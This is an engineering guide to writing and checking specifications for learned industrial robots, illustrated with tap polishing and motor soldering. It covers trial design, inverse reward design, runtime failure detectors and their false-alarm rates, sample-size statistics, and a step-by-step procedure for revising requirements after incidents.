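A disagreement between sources shows the engineer where to look but not which source is right. The polisher may leave some haze on a tap because customers never see the haze, or because the shift is ending. The engineer has to ask the polisher why, and perhaps show the tap to someone who deals with complaints.

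An expert's statements, actions and preferences can all agree on the wrong requirement. A shipyard welder may say that 8 mm is the right weld size, weld 8 mm and prefer the look of 8 mm, although the drawing specifies 5 mm. All three come from the same habit, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

### Varying parts, tools and materials

In trials, the engineer should create conditions that the specification doesn't mention. *FactoryNet* (2026), a collection of industrial robot recordings, includes faults that researchers introduced on purpose. Several of these faults have close equivalents in polishing.

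| Fault in the recordings | Equivalent for a tap | Question for the specification |
|---|---|---|
| A metal screw left in the hole | Grit on the surface | Does the robot stop before dragging it? |
| The fixture shifted sideways | The tap loose in its clamp | Does the robot notice that the tap has moved? |
| No peg in the gripper | No abrasive on the pad | Does the robot check before it starts? |
| A rough or dirty peg | A pad clogged with compound | When must the robot change the pad? |

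A missing peg is a useful test because the arm completes the whole movement without resistance. A robot whose only constraint is a maximum force would stay within that limit without inserting a peg.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Three tap shapes, three metals, three levels of pad wear and three room temperatures give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A well-chosen set of nine trials can include every pair of values, such as thin brass with a worn pad, at least once. It could miss a fault that needs three particular conditions together, so the engineer should add any such combination that worries an expert.

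### Cases that separate two objectives

Sometimes two objectives fit everything the expert has done so far, as with the polisher who might have been limiting either heat or bending. Software can search in simulation for the part on which choosing the wrong objective matters most. For each candidate part, it finds the best action under each objective, then calculates how many points the robot would lose under each objective by taking the action that is best under the other.

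On the 2 mm panels in the earlier example, 10 newtons is the best force under both objectives, so the loss is zero and the test would be useless. On the thin panel, the best force under the heat objective loses 10 points under the bending objective, and the reverse mistake loses 5. The thin panel is therefore worth showing to the polisher.

The engineer can finish a scrap panel under each of the two candidate objectives and ask the polisher which is better, without revealing the settings. The polisher must be allowed to answer "neither", because if both panels are unacceptable, both objectives are probably missing a requirement. If the two objectives would lead to the same result on every part the factory will ever make, the engineer doesn't need to choose between them.

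*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes a related method for engineers who write objectives by hand. The engineer writes a separate objective for each test environment, and software infers a common objective that would explain them all. For taps, the engineer can get the objective's weights right for a thin spout without also having to think about a heavy base.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

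An objective reflects the conditions its writer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact to make a robot careful in other conditions, by treating the written objective as evidence about what the engineer wants rather than as its definition.

It assumes that engineers tend to write objectives that produce good behaviour in the conditions they considered. The software then works backwards:

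P(w | written objective) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate set of true weights, and P(w) is its prior probability. φ is the feature totals that the robot produces when it follows the written objective in the original conditions, so w·φ is that behaviour's score under the candidate weights. β sets the engineer's assumed skill at writing objectives. Z(w) corrects for weights that would give a high score to almost any behaviour.

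Suppose an engineer writes an objective for all-metal taps that penalises each second of polishing by 1 point. A new model then arrives with a plastic ring. The original conditions included no plastic, so the part of φ for touching plastic was zero, and the written objective provides no evidence about that penalty. Penalties of 0, 5 and 20 points remain as plausible as before.

| Path | Time | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 5 | Score, penalty of 20 | Worst case |
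|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the ring | 10 s | −10 | −15 | −30 | −30 |
| Around the ring | 14 s | −14 | −14 | −14 | **−14** |

A robot that takes the written objective literally goes over the ring because this saves four seconds. A cautious robot goes around the ring because that path has the best worst case. The robot can also treat the wide spread of scores for the path over the ring as a warning, and stop to ask the polisher whether the pad may touch plastic.

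Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on simulated maps. A designer wrote an objective for a robot crossing dirt and grass, but the test maps also contained lava. Robots that treated the objective as evidence mostly avoided the lava, while robots that took it literally often drove through it. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when a classifier had first sorted everything into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot sometimes headed for lava that the classifier had labelled as the target. The cautious robot had to infer the objective from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which made it harder to identify what it should be unsure about. Camera software that labels every surface "metal" could cause similar trouble for a polishing robot that encounters the plastic ring.

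The tests used no physical robot and no human designers. The researchers also point out that a cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. For example, it might avoid polishing a new alloy that is easier to work than the old one. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be important, and in a factory the expert can answer many of them.

### Detectors for unfamiliar conditions and uncertain plans

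Once production starts, a runtime failure detector can monitor each attempt and raise an alarm when something seems to be going wrong. Many detectors learn only from successful runs, because deliberately collecting failures is expensive and can be dangerous.

One common approach is to test for unfamiliar inputs. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, do this with two neural networks. The first has fixed, random settings and converts the policy's observations into a list of numbers. The second is trained on successful runs to reproduce those numbers. Because it wasn't trained on unfamiliar scenes, its output there differs more from the first network's, and the size of the difference is the warning score.

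Another approach is to train several policies on the same task and compare their proposed actions, as HG-DAgger does to measure uncertainty. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that training and running several models takes a lot of computing power. Drawing many plans from one policy takes less. Wide variation alone is a poor warning sign, because good plans may pass a clamp on either side. Römer and colleagues therefore measure entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups and high when they are scattered.

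When a policy plans ahead, software can also check it by comparing the successive plans it already produces. If a robot plans 16 movements and carries out 8 before planning again, the last 8 movements of the old plan overlap with the first 8 of the new one. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when these overlapping plans repeatedly differ, or when the policy's internal state is unlike anything in its training data. In tests on six real tasks, each signal worked well on some tasks and poorly on others.

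A robot can still succeed in an unfamiliar scene. Xu and colleagues trained a robot with white and grey towels, then gave it a green one, and it sometimes still wiped up the spill. When they set the detector's alarm threshold using only runs in normal conditions, it at times flagged nearly all the successes in the new conditions. Some of those successes were slow or jerky, and the researchers suggest that a stricter judge might have counted them as failures.

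### Detection rates, false alarms and warning time

Engineers usually set the threshold from the scores of successful runs. If the threshold is the highest score from 10 such runs, a new successful run under the same conditions has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it and causing a false alarm. Using the highest score from more runs lowers that chance.

The table shows results from two studies. False alarms are a share of the successful attempts.

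| Test | Failures detected | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues: real robot folding a rope | 100% | 30% | 33% of the way through the time allowed |
| Römer and colleagues: real robot pushing a chair | 100% | 7% | 27% of the way through the time allowed |
| Ahmed and colleagues: real robot putting a pot and lid on a stove | 8 of 11 | 1, or about 13% | Typically 2 seconds before the operator stopped the arm |
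| Ahmed and colleagues: four simulated tasks | 99% | 3% | Typically 10 steps after the failure began |

Römer and colleagues' detector raises an alarm only if both the scene is unfamiliar and the plans are scattered. Across all five tasks, including three in simulation, it caught about 91 per cent of failures and raised false alarms on 35 per cent of successes. When either signal alone could trigger the alarm, it caught every failure but also flagged 95 per cent of successes. The times in the table run from the start of each attempt, so they don't show how long the operator would have had before any damage.

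*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) matches patterns inside a robot's policy to plain descriptions, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "about to close the gripper". If the policy is about to close the gripper without representing the bowl as near, the software can report a premature grip. On the stove task, the operator usually stopped the robot about two seconds after things went wrong, so the alarms came at roughly the moment of failure. The software's explanation was correct in only 3 of the 8 cases the researchers could score. An engineer can use such an alarm to find the right moment in a recording, but should still ask the expert what went wrong.

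The stove result comes from the best of several versions that the researchers had defined in advance. Detecting 8 out of 11 is also compatible with a true detection rate from about 39 to 94 per cent. Other recent results on real robots are modest. *RAFAIL* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 73.4 per cent on three tasks, against 65.2 per cent for the best alternative, and Xu and colleagues averaged about 74 per cent with the best score for each test. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged as failures, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

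Few of these tasks resemble craft work. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) comes closer. Its data cover plug insertion, screwing and polishing, and include failures that change the force only slightly. Xu and colleagues suggest that sound and touch, which human polishers already rely on, could help detectors react sooner.

### When an alarm is worth having

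Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of taps fail and the detector performs as well as the one in the chair test. Of 1,000 taps, it would flag all 10 bad ones and about 69 good ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be real.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping the robot still pays. In simplified form, it is

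f = p/(1 − p) × d × S/C,

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures detected, S is what an alarm saves on a failing part and C is what a false alarm costs. If 1 per cent of taps fail, the detector catches 80 per cent of them, an early stop saves a £20 tap and each false alarm costs £2 of the polisher's time, the limit is about 8 per cent. If the alarm comes after the scratch and saves only £1 of machine time, the limit drops to 0.4 per cent.

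In the researchers' main simulated tests, even a detector that caught every failure could raise false alarms on only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful attempts before the alarms outweighed its benefit. Failed attempts in these tests wasted time but broke nothing, so a factory where failures damage expensive parts could tolerate more false alarms.

An alarm must also trigger a useful response. In one group of 66 simulated failures, only 14 included a point from which the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding if it carried on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a short recovery routine of pausing, releasing the object if necessary and drawing back. In some other tests, the same routine made things worse. For polishing, the safest first response is probably to lift the pad, provided this doesn't leave a mark.

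An alarm whose threshold is set to limit false alarms can still come too late. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) argues that earlier statistical guarantees don't cover both false alarms and late ones, and proposes setting the threshold to account for both. An engineer should therefore test how much of the part is already damaged when the alarm sounds.

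### Why a confident robot can be wrong

These detectors flag situations that differ from the policy's training data or in which its output is uncertain. A robot with the wrong objective may show neither sign. If every demonstration contains an 8 mm weld, several policies trained on those demonstrations will all propose an 8 mm weld. Because the policies agree closely and the scene resembles the demonstrations, the detectors will not raise an alarm, even if the weld should be a different size.

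*Body and Soul* (2026) estimates that 43 per cent of the failures in its tests of robot policies involved a wrong decision, not just a badly executed movement. In 24 per cent of failures, the robot went for the wrong target, and in 19 per cent it lost track of the order of the steps or its progress, all of which can happen even when the robot moves smoothly.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses separate checks for erratic movement and for steady movement that isn't completing the task. For steady movement, a model that interprets images checks whether the robot is making progress. This can catch a robot that polishes the wrong side of a tap, but only if someone has specified which side is right, so the check can't supply missing requirements.

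The robot's own report of success is also weak evidence. In the motor soldering run, the policy's confidence that both failed cables were in place was above 95 per cent. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studied simulated attempts that a robot had wrongly marked as successful. The robot's joint and motion data differed from those of actual successes, but the speed differences were about one part in a thousand, too small for a real robot's sensors to detect.

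False reports of success can also spoil later steps. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) deliberately corrupted the success signals of a robot that works through a series of commands. Errors in 10 per cent of the signals did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of completion hurt performance far more than failures to report it, probably because the robot moved on before finishing the current command.

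The engineer can find errors of this kind only by comparing the work with something outside the policy. One way is to have an expert closely inspect a random sample of parts that raised no alarm and passed every test. Sampled welds should also go to the people who do the next job.

### What a number of successful trials proves

Kim and colleagues counted two failures in 324 insertions, or 0.62 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 0.07 to 2.2 per cent. If the true rate were 2.2 per cent, 324 insertions would produce two or fewer failures only about 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 0.07 per cent, they would produce two or more about as rarely.

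Showing that failures are really rare takes many more trials. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the engineer needs

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

A single failure raises the required number of insertions from 3,000 to about 4,700. At three insertions per motor and 167 motors per shift, 3,000 insertions take about six shifts. That is practical for a factory that was going to solder the motors anyway, but a workshop that polishes 20 large castings a month would find it much harder to run that many trials.

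Neither calculation covers conditions that never occurred in the trials. If a supplier later sends a springier cable for 5 per cent of production, and the robot fails on 40 per cent of those cables, that cause alone produces an overall failure rate of 0.05 × 0.4 = 2 per cent. Even 3,000 perfect trials with the old cable would not reveal this problem. The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of future work, but in this case they include none of the springier cable.

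Trials can also miss rare conditions by chance. A condition that affects one part in 1,000 has a 72 per cent chance of not appearing in 324 trials. The engineer should introduce such conditions deliberately and report their results separately, because a few failures with grit on the pad would barely change an average over thousands of clean taps. Repeated trials on the same ten taps are also not independent, so they provide little evidence about an eleventh tap.

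The count also includes only failures that somebody can detect, so weak acceptance tests make the failure rate look lower than it is.

### From an incident to a revised requirement

An alarm, a rejected part and an expert's takeover can all lead back to a specification gap. The engineer can handle them with one procedure:

1. **Keep the evidence.** Set the part aside and save the recording, including the period before anyone noticed the problem. Note the batch, tool, fixture and software version.
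2. **Find when it began.** Go through the recording with an expert and mark the earliest sign of trouble. This may be well before the alarm or the takeover.
3. **Find the requirement that applied.** Check whether the robot broke it or met it, to tell a fault in the robot from a gap in the specification. If the part is good, the alarm or acceptance test may be too strict.
4. **Write the smallest change that would have prevented the problem.** Record the old value, the new one and the evidence for the change.
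5. **Try the change on old recordings.** Count the bad parts it would have caught and the good ones it would have rejected.
6. **Retest the robot.** Recreate the original fault, then try nearby conditions and ordinary parts. Keep the fault as a permanent test for later versions.
7. **Check other work.** Inspect parts made under the old rule, and look for other steps that use the same rule.
8. **Get outside approval.** Ask an expert who did not write the change to review it before production resumes, and start a new count of trials.

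In the soldering run, the robot had followed its completion test on both loose cables, so under step 3 the fault is a gap in the test. The team fixed the test with the 0.5-second rule and did not have to retrain the learned policy, because the test was separate from it.

The new rule was stress-tested in only 60 trials. Some were normal insertions, and the paper does not report how many. If half contained the fault, a perfect score would still be compatible with missing up to about 9.5 per cent of such faults. The two failures in 324 occurred under the old rule, so the factory needs a new count for the revised one.

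In step 7, the robot uses the same 95 per cent threshold to decide when the soldering iron has reached the joint, so an engineer should check whether a vibrating iron can pass that test too early. The engineer should also review the robot's automatic recoveries. During the run, it gave up on an insertion and fetched a new cable three times, or in about 0.9 per cent of cases. No bad motor resulted, but if all three cables had oversized tips, the specification may need a limit on tip size.

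Not every incident needs a new rule. If someone drops a tap and scratches it, a new polishing constraint would only slow the robot down. The engineer can log the incident and see whether it happens again. But if an incident could have injured someone, the robot stays off while the engineer reopens the risk assessment.
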